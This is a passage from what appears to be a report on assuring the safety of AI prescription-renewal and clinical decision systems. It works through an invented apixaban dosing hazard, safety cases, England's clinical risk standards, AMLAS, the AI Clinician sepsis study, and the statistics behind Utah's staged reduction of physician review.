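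A language model's later explanation of its decision is a poor substitute for a stored input and a rule's result. A reviewer can check the input and result against each other, but the model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in the decision.

Suppose the woman's third renewal, on 15 October 2026, had been for 90 days instead of 30. In this version of events, the service lets the system issue renewals first and has doctors review them afterwards. On 3 December, 19 days after she turned 80, she goes to hospital with a bleeding stomach. She is still taking 5 mg twice daily. The log entry for the renewal reads:

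| Field | Entry for 15 October |
|---|---|
| Data seen | Age 79, born 14 November 1946; weight 58 kg on 15 September; creatinine 1.1 mg/dL on 10 March, overdue; no painkillers, according to the patient |
| Rule version | Dose rule 5, installed on 1 October; result: 5 mg is correct |
| Model version | Interview model 2.3, unchanged since June |
| Action | Renewed apixaban 5 mg twice daily for 90 days |
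| Authority | Blood thinner protocol, approved by the medical director |
| Named prescriber | Dr A, who did not open the case |
| Reviewer | Dr B, who approved it on 16 October after 14 seconds |

The data on her age and weight were correct, so the investigator looks at the rule. The September entry shows that the old rule, dose rule 4, used her age on the last day of the supply. Rule 5 used her age on the day of issue. Rule 4 would have stopped a 90-day renewal because the supply ran until 12 January, almost two months after her birthday.

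The release record shows that the medical director approved rule 5 and the head of engineering then installed it. Neither had tested it on a patient about to turn 80. The medical director is responsible for the rule and the head of engineering for the installation, and both are probably at fault. The medical director is also responsible for the overdue creatinine test, because the protocol allowed a renewal without a new result.

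Dr B answers for the review, but the extent of any fault depends on the working conditions. If Dr B could take as long as necessary but spent 14 seconds, Dr B is partly at fault. If a manager had scheduled 200 cases an hour, leaving Dr B 18 seconds for each, the manager shares the fault. Dr A only supplied a name. Under Utah's agreement, Dr A would probably escape discipline, though the woman could still sue.

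But she might receive no compensation. Apixaban causes some bleeds even at the correct dose, and a court would normally require her to show that the lower dose would probably have prevented hers. The company or hospital could therefore be at fault without being liable, but it would still owe her an explanation. The medical director should phone her, tell her about the rule and restore the old version that day.

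The medical director should then search the log for every patient who turns 80 during a supply renewed under rule 5. A doctor can phone these patients and correct their doses before anyone else bleeds.

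## Building the safety case before use

The hospital in this example learned only after a patient bled that its new dose rule ignored birthdays that fell before the patient's supply of medication ran out. One test on an imaginary patient a month short of 80 would have exposed the flaw before release. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power plan such tests as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

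### Claim, argument, evidence and setting

A safety case for the apixaban renewals might claim that the service never sends a dose that will be wrong on any day of the supply. The argument is that a fixed rule checks the dose for the first and last day, and no other part of the system can send a prescription. The evidence is test results for the rule and for the restriction on sending. The context is one hospital whose laboratory results reach the system. If a second hospital installs the same software without that connection, the argument fails there, even though the test results haven't changed. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for every safety case to list its assumptions and context, because the argument holds only while they do.

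Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. The main claim is at the top and branches into smaller claims, down to the evidence that supports them. Separate boxes state the assumptions, for example that the patient's bathroom scales are accurate to within a kilogram. Readers can spot a claim with no evidence under it much more easily than in 80 pages of prose.

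A benchmark score can be evidence in a safety case, but someone has to show how it supports the claim. For instance, the study of 500 urgent-care consultations that Doctronic gave Utah provides little evidence about whether a prescription renewal has the right dose. A more accurate program can also be less safe. A program that reads 99% of pill bottles correctly is dangerous if its errors all turn 2.5 mg into 5 mg, while one that reads 90% correctly could be safe if it rejects the other 10% and a person reads those labels.

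A hospital needs its own safety case even for a cleared product, because regulatory clearance determines only whether a company may market the product for an intended use. Yang and colleagues point out that approval works best for stable products with limited functions, which a regulator can assess at a particular moment. The FDA now lets manufacturers agree some software changes with it in advance, but this suits planned updates better than unexpected changes in how a general-purpose model behaves. Clearance also doesn't establish whether anyone at a particular hospital reads the escalation queue on Saturdays.

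### From the clinical task to the remaining risk

The work follows a fixed order. For the risk that a patient runs out of tablets, for example, the team first describes the clinical task: who asks for a renewal, what the system may do, who takes over when it stops, and when the pharmacy closes.

Next, the team looks for hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm. Her having no apixaban on Saturday is a hazard, and the stroke that might follow is the harm. A smudged label that the system couldn't read is one possible cause of the hazard. A doctor, a pharmacist, an engineer and a patient can find most hazards by asking, for each action, what happens if it is late, missing, wrong or meant for someone else.

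The team then rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. If the service holds 200 renewals a month for a clinician and 5% of them get no answer in time, ten patients a month run out of tablets. Few of them will have a stroke in any given week, but the risk recurs every month, so a low rating would be wrong.

The team uses the rating to set a testable safety requirement, such as "A clinician decides every held apixaban case at least 24 hours before the last tablet." "Urgent cases get prompt attention" is too vague to test. Testers could submit 300 invented cases, including some on nights and holidays. If clinicians decided all 300 in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If the Sunday cases were late, the hospital would add a duty clinician and repeat the test.

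Finally, the team records the risks that remain. For example, a patient who contacts the service with one tablet left can't get an answer 24 hours before she runs out, however many staff are available. Either someone with the authority to accept that risk signs the entry, or the team adds another control, such as a reminder ten days before the supply ends.

### England's two clinical safety standards

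In England, this work follows two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

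NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The log must track each hazard from discovery through rating and control to monitoring, and record when entries changed.

There are two standards because a manufacturer can't know how each hospital will set up its product. For the apixaban service, the manufacturer would log the danger that the dose rule uses the wrong date, and the hospital would log the danger that nobody covers the queue on a holiday. Some hazards involve both. If the software expects creatinine in mg/dL and the laboratory sends µmol/L, each side may assume the other handles the conversion, so both should test it.

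According to the national review, health and care bodies have a legal duty to "have regard to" the current versions of the clinical risk management standards. This is weaker than the legal requirement to comply described in NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind care organisations and IT suppliers more firmly. Whatever the legal duty, a company that wants NHS customers has to meet DCB0129.

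The standards also don't fully cover agentic systems. NHS England says they don't adequately address the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory and knew of no other standard that could replace these two. They also said that the missing subjects included AI, interactions between complex systems and monitoring after launch. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, and the agency plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

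### Assuring a component that learned from data

A reviewer can read the instructions that ordinary software follows, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so the reviewer also has to examine its data and training. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the original version, and Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

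AMLAS starts with the hazards of the whole system and derives what one trained component must do to control them. For example, the renewal service might use an image model to read the dose from a photograph of the patient's pill bottle. The table applies the six stages of AMLAS to this model, using invented requirements.

| Stage | Work for the label reader |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe its role: it reads the drug and dose, and a later step compares them with the dispensing record |
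| 2. Requirements | Turn "do not continue an outdated dose" into a target: misread 2.5 mg as 5 mg in fewer than 1 in 1,000 photographs, and reject blurred ones |
| 3. Data | Collect photographs from many pharmacies and phones, with glare, curved labels and torn edges. Keep separate sets for training and testing |
| 4. Training | Record which models the developers tried and why they chose this one |
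| 5. Verification | Test the model on photographs that it has never processed |
| 6. Deployment | Install it in the service and check that patients' phones, the later steps and the handling of rejected photographs all work together |

The stages feed back into one another. If verification shows that glare causes misreadings, the team tightens the requirement and collects more photographs with glare. AMLAS also supplies argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. They save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that a reused argument can be dangerous in a setting it doesn't fit.

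AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, which limits its use here. Paterson and colleagues state that they are primarily concerned with traditional components rather than large language models. The label reader fits this description because every photograph has a correct answer, but the model that interviews the patient doesn't, since a conversation can go well or badly in many ways. A team could use AMLAS for the label reader and treat the interviewing model as unreliable by default, with fixed rules between its output and the prescription.

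### The AI Clinician

The best-documented attempt to apply AMLAS to a system that makes a series of treatment decisions concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care: accountability and safety*. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, while excess fluid builds up in the body. The right doses change with the patient's condition, so doctors decide on them again every few hours.

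*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London developed to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston into four-hour blocks and trained the system on them. The system assigns each block to one of 750 patient states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations.

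The system learned by reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the actions that bring the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. The researchers estimated that the system's choices were, on average, reliably better than the clinicians'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

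### Why the 2018 results were hard to trust

No patient in the study received treatment chosen by the AI Clinician. The researchers had to estimate from old records what would have happened if they had, a method called off-policy evaluation. Critics soon questioned the results, and there are good reasons to doubt such estimates.

Patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations may have been less ill to begin with. Doctors give very high doses of vasopressors mostly to patients already close to death. A system that rarely recommends such doses would match the treatment of survivors more often, even if its advice helped nobody.

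Long sequences of decisions also leave little data. Suppose the doctors' doses matched the system's half the time, independently at each decision. Over two days, or 12 decisions, only about 4 of the 17,083 patients would have received matching treatment throughout (17,083 × 0.5¹²). Statistical methods can use partial matches by giving some patients more weight, but then a handful of unusual patients can determine the result.

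Patient records omit facts that doctors act on. For example, hospitals can't record the fluid that a patient loses through the skin and breath. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that a system might therefore recommend more fluid even when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, cautions that reinforcement learning systems can copy bad practice if people use them improperly. The underlying difficulty, according to Lu, Shahn and colleagues in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, is that researchers can evaluate a game-playing program by letting it play, but letting an untested treatment policy treat patients could be unsafe.

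### Testing the AI Clinician against four hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues at Imperial and York then applied part of AMLAS to find out how often the AI Clinician recommended something plainly dangerous, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). This question was narrower and could be answered better from old records. Experts do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore the limits safely, so the team used expert opinion and earlier studies to define four scenarios in which a patient gets far too little or far too much of either treatment.

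| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, despite low pressure in both the arteries and the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| The highest fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

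The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than human clinicians in all four scenarios. The difference was statistically significant in all but the third scenario, which was rare.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 from the reward whenever a decision in the training records fell into one of the four scenarios. They chose the size of this penalty by trial and error. The clinicians had made unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, or 2.2%. The original system made them at 20,079 points and the retrained one at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

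More than half of that improvement came from the original system. The retraining removed 1,150 of its unsafe recommendations, or 5.7%, and left almost 19,000. A penalty makes the software less likely to recommend a dangerous dose but doesn't rule it out. A fixed rule outside the model could have blocked all the remaining unsafe recommendations identifiable from the record, although a clinician would then have had to choose another dose.

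The researchers also estimated the overall value of each policy. The original scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the clinicians 0. They concluded that making the policy safer had reduced its performance only slightly. But only the retrained version's score includes the new penalties, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They also come from the same kind of off-policy estimate that made the 2018 results doubtful.

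The clinicians' figures also need careful interpretation. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill, perhaps deliberately. The researchers tried to exclude people whose doctors had limited or withdrawn active treatment, but some dying patients remained in the data. Certain patients with bleeding around the brain also need high blood pressure. The 54% in the first row is therefore not an error rate, and a system that improves on it isn't necessarily better than good doctors.

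For a system that acts repeatedly, the study's main weakness is that it scored each recommendation at a point the patient had reached under the doctors' care. It can't show what condition a patient would be in after the AI Clinician had chosen six doses in a row.

Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. They didn't test the system in use or measure what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions, and they name hazards they left out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure. Their study is best read as evidence for only the part of a safety case that covers four specific hazards.

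### What followed

Later research studied the doctors who would receive the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescribing. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports an experiment in a physical simulation that included unsafe recommendations, which an independent panel of intensive care doctors had checked. The researchers concede that there is no agreed standard for safe sepsis treatment. A system that improves on ordinary care must sometimes recommend something unusual, and a doctor may not be able to tell whether the recommendation is better or dangerous.

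*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, concludes that most studies of AI for sepsis treatment still rely on past data and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence. The AI Clinician was a proof of concept that its developers never intended for direct use on patients.

Apixaban dosing is easier to test in one respect, because the drug's label defines the dose by age, weight and creatinine, so a tester can know the right answer in advance. The hard part is making sure the patient's values are correct and current.

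### Adding ethics and general-purpose models

A safety case that covers only wrong doses can make a service look safer while it gets worse for some patients. Suppose the hospital refuses every apixaban renewal without a recent creatinine result. Fewer people get the wrong dose, but patients who can't travel to a laboratory may run out of tablets. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, want the safety case to include such trade-offs.

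BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers ethical questions such as fairness and privacy as well as physical harm. An integrated case connects these with the technical evidence, so that a reader can trace a decision through both. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes attending to the setting and putting more effort where the risk is greater. The proposal applies to both narrow systems and those built on general-purpose models, whose broad abilities can produce hazards that nobody specified. For the renewal service, it would require the hospital to compare how often patients without transport, a smartphone or fluent English lose their supply, and to decide whether home blood tests should accompany the stricter rule.

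Leading AI developers have also adopted safety cases in their policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how the field has used them and argue from safety science that building a safety case should start early in development and continue after deployment. But a hospital that buys access to someone else's model starts its own case too late to influence the training, and may know little about how it was done.

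General templates can help such a hospital identify what kind of argument it is making. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates demonstrative arguments, which show that layers of control together meet the safety criteria, from comparative ones, which infer safety from a comparison. For example, a hospital could argue demonstratively that a fixed rule blocks every outdated dose, or comparatively that the service makes fewer dose errors than its doctors. The strength of the comparative argument depends on how well the doctors perform and how accurately their errors are counted. The AI Clinician study relied heavily on comparison because nobody could define the correct dose.

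Fan and colleagues propose evaluating medical agentic systems on six things: task performance, reliability of the process, traceability of the evidence, safety, clinical usefulness and performance in outside settings. The list is a useful checklist for the evidence, but it doesn't show which hazards matter for apixaban.

### A worked hazard: an outdated dose

A hospital service renews apixaban for adults with atrial fibrillation who already take it. It may renew the current dose for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not change it. The hazard is that the service renews the woman's apixaban at a dose that no longer suits her. A dose of 5 mg becomes too high when she turns 80, and 2.5 mg becomes too low if she later gains 3 kg.

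To rate the hazard, suppose that 1,000 patients use the service for apixaban, 40 of them turn 80 each year, and 10 of those 40 need a different dose as a result. With 90-day supplies and birthdays spread evenly, those 10 patients spend an average of 45 days on the wrong dose before their next renewal. If that renewal repeats the mistake, they stay on the wrong dose. Without controls, the hazard is certain to occur every year and could kill someone, so the hospital can't accept it.

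The service may send a renewal only if the recorded facts are current and give the same dose on the first and last days of the supply. Checking those two days is enough because age is the only one of the three facts that changes on a known date, and it only goes up.

| Cause | Control | Evidence needed before launch | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| She turns 80 during the supply | A fixed rule checks the first and last day | Correct results in 750 boundary cases | Her recorded date of birth is wrong |
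| Her recorded weight is old | The rule stops a renewal if the weight is overdue | Tests with missing and overdue weights; a comparison of home and clinic scales | Her weight has changed since she last measured it |
| Her kidneys have got worse | The rule requires a current creatinine result | Planted results that are high, missing or in the wrong unit | Her kidneys have declined since the last test |
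| Her cardiologist has changed the dose | Any conflict between the bottle, dispensing record and clinic record stops the renewal | Test patients with each kind of conflict | The cardiologist told her by phone and recorded nothing |
| A fact changes after the doctor approves | The system repeats every check just before sending | Test patients whose facts change between steps | She doesn't know about the change or doesn't report it |
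| A new version of the rule contains an error | Engineers rerun all tests before each release | A deliberately faulty rule, which the tests must catch | The error affects a case that no test covers |

The 750 boundary cases combine a few values of each fact. Age has five values: still 79 when the supply ends, turning 80 on the last day, turning 80 halfway through, 80 from the start, and unknown. Weight also has five (59.9, 60.0 and 60.1 kg, missing and overdue), as does creatinine (1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 mg/dL, missing and overdue). The team tests each of the 125 combinations with three lengths of supply and two current doses. A pharmacist should work out the correct answers from the label without looking at the code, because otherwise the tests may only confirm that the program does what its programmer thought it should.

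The whole system needs a separate test because the rule could be perfect and still be given the wrong weight. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these renewals goes out at an outdated dose, the hospital would need 2,995 simulated renewals in a row without a failure. If one failed, the hospital would need about 4,700 in total. Every simulated renewal should involve a patient whose dose is due to change, since such patients are rare in an ordinary mix.

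Some risk remains even if the system passes every test. This service treats a creatinine result as current for six months, but the woman's kidneys could fail a week after her blood test. The medical director can accept this risk or shorten the interval. A sensible compromise would be a blood test every three months for patients whose dose depends on the result. Under the dose rule, that includes the woman at 79, but not after she turns 80 if her weight stays the same.

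The hazard log should name the person who accepted the remaining risk, give the date, and list the events that reopen the decision. These events would include a new drug label, a new model version, a change of laboratory, and any renewal issued at an outdated dose.

### Authors who want to launch

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead. They can fill it with successful tests without anyone noticing which tests they never ran. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people responsible for it had widely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

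To make this less likely, the hospital's team should set the requirements and pass marks before testing and keep the failed tests in the case. A second team, which doesn't report to the people launching the service, should try to refute the argument and write its objections into the document. The hospital can also test its reviewers by having a safety officer secretly add the faulty birthday rule to the case. If the reviewers approve it, their approval of the rest is weak evidence that the case is sound.

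Under England's arrangement, the manufacturer and the hospital each assess the product's risks, which provides a second look. But both may want the product in use, so this doesn't replace an independent critic. The AI Clinician study had a similar weakness because some of its researchers had developed the system, though they were open about its limits.

The objection is strong when only the people who wrote the safety case read it. But it is a poor reason to skip the safety case, because the same hopeful people would then launch the same system with fewer of their reasons in writing. Others can check assumptions that are written down. For example, if the case states that the hospital assumes bathroom scales are accurate, a critic can test that by weighing some patients.

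### Too many paths to test

No number of successful test conversations can cover every way an agentic system can reach a decision. If each renewal involves only ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible combinations for one renewal and about 10³⁶ for a series of 12. Free conversation adds many more.

The best approach is to let only the program that applies the dose rule send prescriptions, which limits what every path can lead to. The team can then test that program with 750 cases. Security testers should also check that no other route to the pharmacy exists by trying to send a prescription that bypasses the rule.

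That leaves the paths on which nothing gets sent, such as a lost request or a case that sits in a queue. A simple timer that runs outside the agent can cover these. It alerts a clinician if a patient has five days of tablets left and no decision has been made, whatever caused the delay.

Neither control helps if the interviewing model records a false but plausible fact, such as 68 kg when the patient said 58. Asking the patient to confirm the number on screen would catch many such errors. The hospital can estimate how many remain only from a large sample of real or realistic conversations, and some of that evidence will come after launch. Until it has a credible estimate, the hospital should make a weaker safety claim and keep requiring a doctor to approve every apixaban renewal.

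## Reducing human review in stages and monitoring afterwards

Utah's pilots reduce human review in stages, because having a doctor approve every renewal takes up much of the time the system is supposed to save. At first, a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect. Later, the system sends prescriptions and a clinician checks all of them afterwards. In the final stage, clinicians check only a sample.

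For the woman on apixaban, review before issue can stop a 5 mg prescription that has become too strong for her. Review after issue can still protect her if a doctor checks the prescription before she starts the new tablets. For example, if the system renews her supply five days before the old one runs out and a doctor checks the renewal within two days, there is time to phone her and the pharmacy. Sampling gives her little protection because a doctor will probably not see her case. It is mainly useful for estimating how often the system goes wrong and finding causes that the hospital can fix for later patients.

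### The stages in Utah's pilots

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets the length of the first two stages by the number of patients. Nolla's agreement for its acne pilot has a similar sequence, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review after issue | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
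| Nolla | Two physicians approve every prescription for four weeks, covering at least 100 patients | Follows the first stage | Monthly checks |

August AI, which renews long-term medicines for stable adults, also starts with human review before renewals are issued and moves to review afterwards in later phases (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

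A total number of patients doesn't guarantee enough experience with any one drug. Doctronic's list has about 190 medicines, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average about 1.3 renewals per medicine. The first stage could end without a single apixaban renewal. Nolla's four-week first stage may be too short to show whether patients are improving, because acne treatments often take two or three months to work.

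Press accounts of Doctronic's stages differ from the contract. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicines, after which the system works alone. A count for each class would be stricter than the contract, but the contract puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin, so aspirin could make up most of the 250. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) describes the second stage as a 10% sample, whereas the contract requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The state could have changed these terms since signing, because the agreement lets the director of the AI office amend Doctronic's plan in writing.

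The signed contract names benchmarks but sets no pass marks. Doctronic must measure how often the system approves a request, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later stages add measures such as requests for a human reviewer and patient satisfaction. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), officials promised that the system would have to show consistent safety in each phase before the next began. Without pass marks, Doctronic and the state could disagree about whether the system had met that condition. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety, since a system that approved every request would score 100%.

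A pass mark is useful only if the stage includes enough cases. Suppose a contract required physicians to agree with the system in at least 95 of 100 cases. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time. The agreement rate also counts a disagreement about vitamin D the same as one about the blood thinner apixaban, so the contract needs a separate limit on dangerous errors.

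### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The table converts the published percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Share | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommends renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| The first physician agrees | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
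| The first physician wants more information, but a second would renew | 6% of recommendations | 43 |
| Neither physician would renew yet | 3% of recommendations | 22 |
| The system escalates the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
| The physician agrees with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| The physician finds it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The number matters because 91% agreement in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 89% to 93%.

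Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That figure combines the 91% of recommendations that the first physician supported with the 6% that only the second supported. A second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If both physicians decided by coin toss, the first would agree with the system 50% of the time, and the combined figure would be 75%. A fair check would also send some approved cases to a second physician, who might object to them.

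The physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asked about ibuprofen, they could agree with it and both could be wrong. In the 22 cases where they disagreed with it, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. In the first stage, a doctor can wait for those results before approving the renewal. Once the system issues prescriptions before a doctor reviews them, all 22 could reach the pharmacy before anyone objects.

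About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Using a published scale, Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between its system and physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. These results are encouraging, but doctors were approving every prescription, so the results can't show what the system would do unsupervised.

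The state defended the needless escalations, writing in its data sheet that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". Caution is the right priority for a pilot, as long as a doctor answers the escalated cases before patients run out of tablets. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. Tuning could make the published figures look better while making the service less safe. Suppose the tuned system stops escalating 80 of the 87 overly cautious cases, but also 10 of the 193 that needed a doctor. Physicians would then agree with 183 of the remaining 190 escalations, or 96% instead of 69%, even though ten patients had lost a review they needed. Doctronic should test any tuning on stored cases and report how many correct escalations are lost.

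### Later data and the independent review

Figures for January to September are less favorable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER published them on 22 October, according to Nonalgorithmic. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

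The low completion rate and the earlier 72% may count different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Some patients may have asked for a drug that isn't on the list, failed the identity check or given up halfway. Without a breakdown, nobody can tell how many of these patients went without medicine.

The 13 flagged renewals are also hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals physicians reviewed. The rate would be 2.2% if they had reviewed 600, close to the 3% in the earlier data, but 6.5% if they had reviewed 200. A flagged renewal isn't necessarily harmful, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. Still, 13 cases in which two physicians saw a safety problem are a good reason to find the causes before reducing review.

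Ten volunteer clinicians are carrying out an independent review of the pilot, which the state began by the summer. They provide a useful check on Doctronic's own physicians, but the state could more easily demand deadlines and a published method from a paid auditor. In June the state told Reason that it was exploring the use of third-party auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). When Utah announced further pilots in October, officials promised oversight by third-party evaluators (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Such evaluators should choose which cases they review and have access to patients' outside records, or they will miss the same facts as the system.

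### What a small pilot can rule out

Suppose a pilot has n patients and none suffers a serious event. If the true risk per patient is p and the patients are independent, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Patients without a serious event | Highest compatible risk | Events this risk would cause in 10,000 patients |
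|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

Finding no serious harm in Doctronic's first 250 patients would therefore rule out a disastrous system but not one that seriously harmed 1 patient in 100. These limits also assume that somebody notices every event. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harms it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a stroke may never tell the company. If Doctronic learned of only half the events, having none reported among 250 patients would be compatible with a risk as high as 2.4%.

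A doctor who corrects a dangerous dose before the renewal is issued prevents the injury that would have revealed the error. The hospital should therefore count the wrong renewals that the system would have issued without a doctor's review, as well as injuries. In the first stage, this count is the best available evidence about the later stages.

Counting outcomes alone would be a poor way to monitor apixaban dosing. In the invented figures used earlier, 1.5 in 100 patients on the drug have a major bleed each year. Among 250 patients followed for 90 days, about one bleed would occur even if every dose were correct, and there is a 40% chance that none would. The hospital therefore couldn't tell whether the system was safe from whether a bleed occurred. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled bleeding rate over 90 days, it would need roughly 6,300 patients in the service and 6,300 in a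 comparison group.

Agreement with physicians is easier to measure but doesn't establish a good outcome either. The system and the doctor can both renew a drug the patient no longer needs or won't take. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The published results don't support this claim because they have no comparison group of patients who renewed their prescriptions the usual way.

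### What a sample can find

In the final stage, the question is whether the sample will contain any of the errors. If doctors review a random 10% of renewals and the month's total includes five wrong ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

A 5% sample, the lowest share the agreement allows, has a 23% chance of containing at least one of the five wrong renewals. Doctors must also recognise the error. If they catch 60% of the errors they review, a 10% sample has only a 27% chance of revealing any of the five. A 10% sample would be 95% likely to contain a wrong renewal only if there were at least 29 in a month.

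Sampling is also slow to find an error that repeats for one patient. If the woman's dose is wrong and each renewal has a 10% chance of review, there is a 52% chance that a doctor has reviewed at least one of her first seven renewals. With 90-day supplies, the seventh renewal comes almost 18 months after the first.

The hospital can improve on a simple random sample, without hiring more doctors, by reviewing a larger share of the riskier renewals. Suppose it handles 10,000 renewals a month, including 400 for blood thinners, and its doctors can review 1,000. A simple 10% sample would cover about 40 of the blood thinner renewals. The doctors could instead review all 400 and a random 600 of the other 9,600. They would see fewer renewals of vitamins and allergy tablets, where mistakes usually do less harm. The hospital would have to correct for this uneven sampling when estimating the overall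 error rate.

In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects to staged pilots in general, warning that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous as the system takes on more of the work. The arithmetic supports this concern for dangerous drugs, although continuous review is worth little if a hurried doctor approves everything. A service could move drugs through the stages separately, reviewing only a sample of vitamin D renewals while a doctor still approved every apixaban renewal. If 1,000 apixaban patients each went through four renewals without a wrong decision, the hospital could conclude that fewer than about 0.3% of patients would get a wrong renewal in a year. It could not treat the 4,000 renewals as independent cases, because the same missing fact can affect all four of a patient's renewals.

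### What to watch after release

The hospital should look for strokes, major bleeds and gaps in treatment among everyone who used the service. Asking patients at their next renewal could miss some of these, because those who had a stroke or stopped taking the drug may not come back. Someone needs to contact patients who don't return and, where the law and the patient's consent allow it, check their hospital records. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can also reveal a worsening condition. To find renewals where signs of this were missed, the hospital could review the last renewal of every patient who needed emergency care within 90 days of it.
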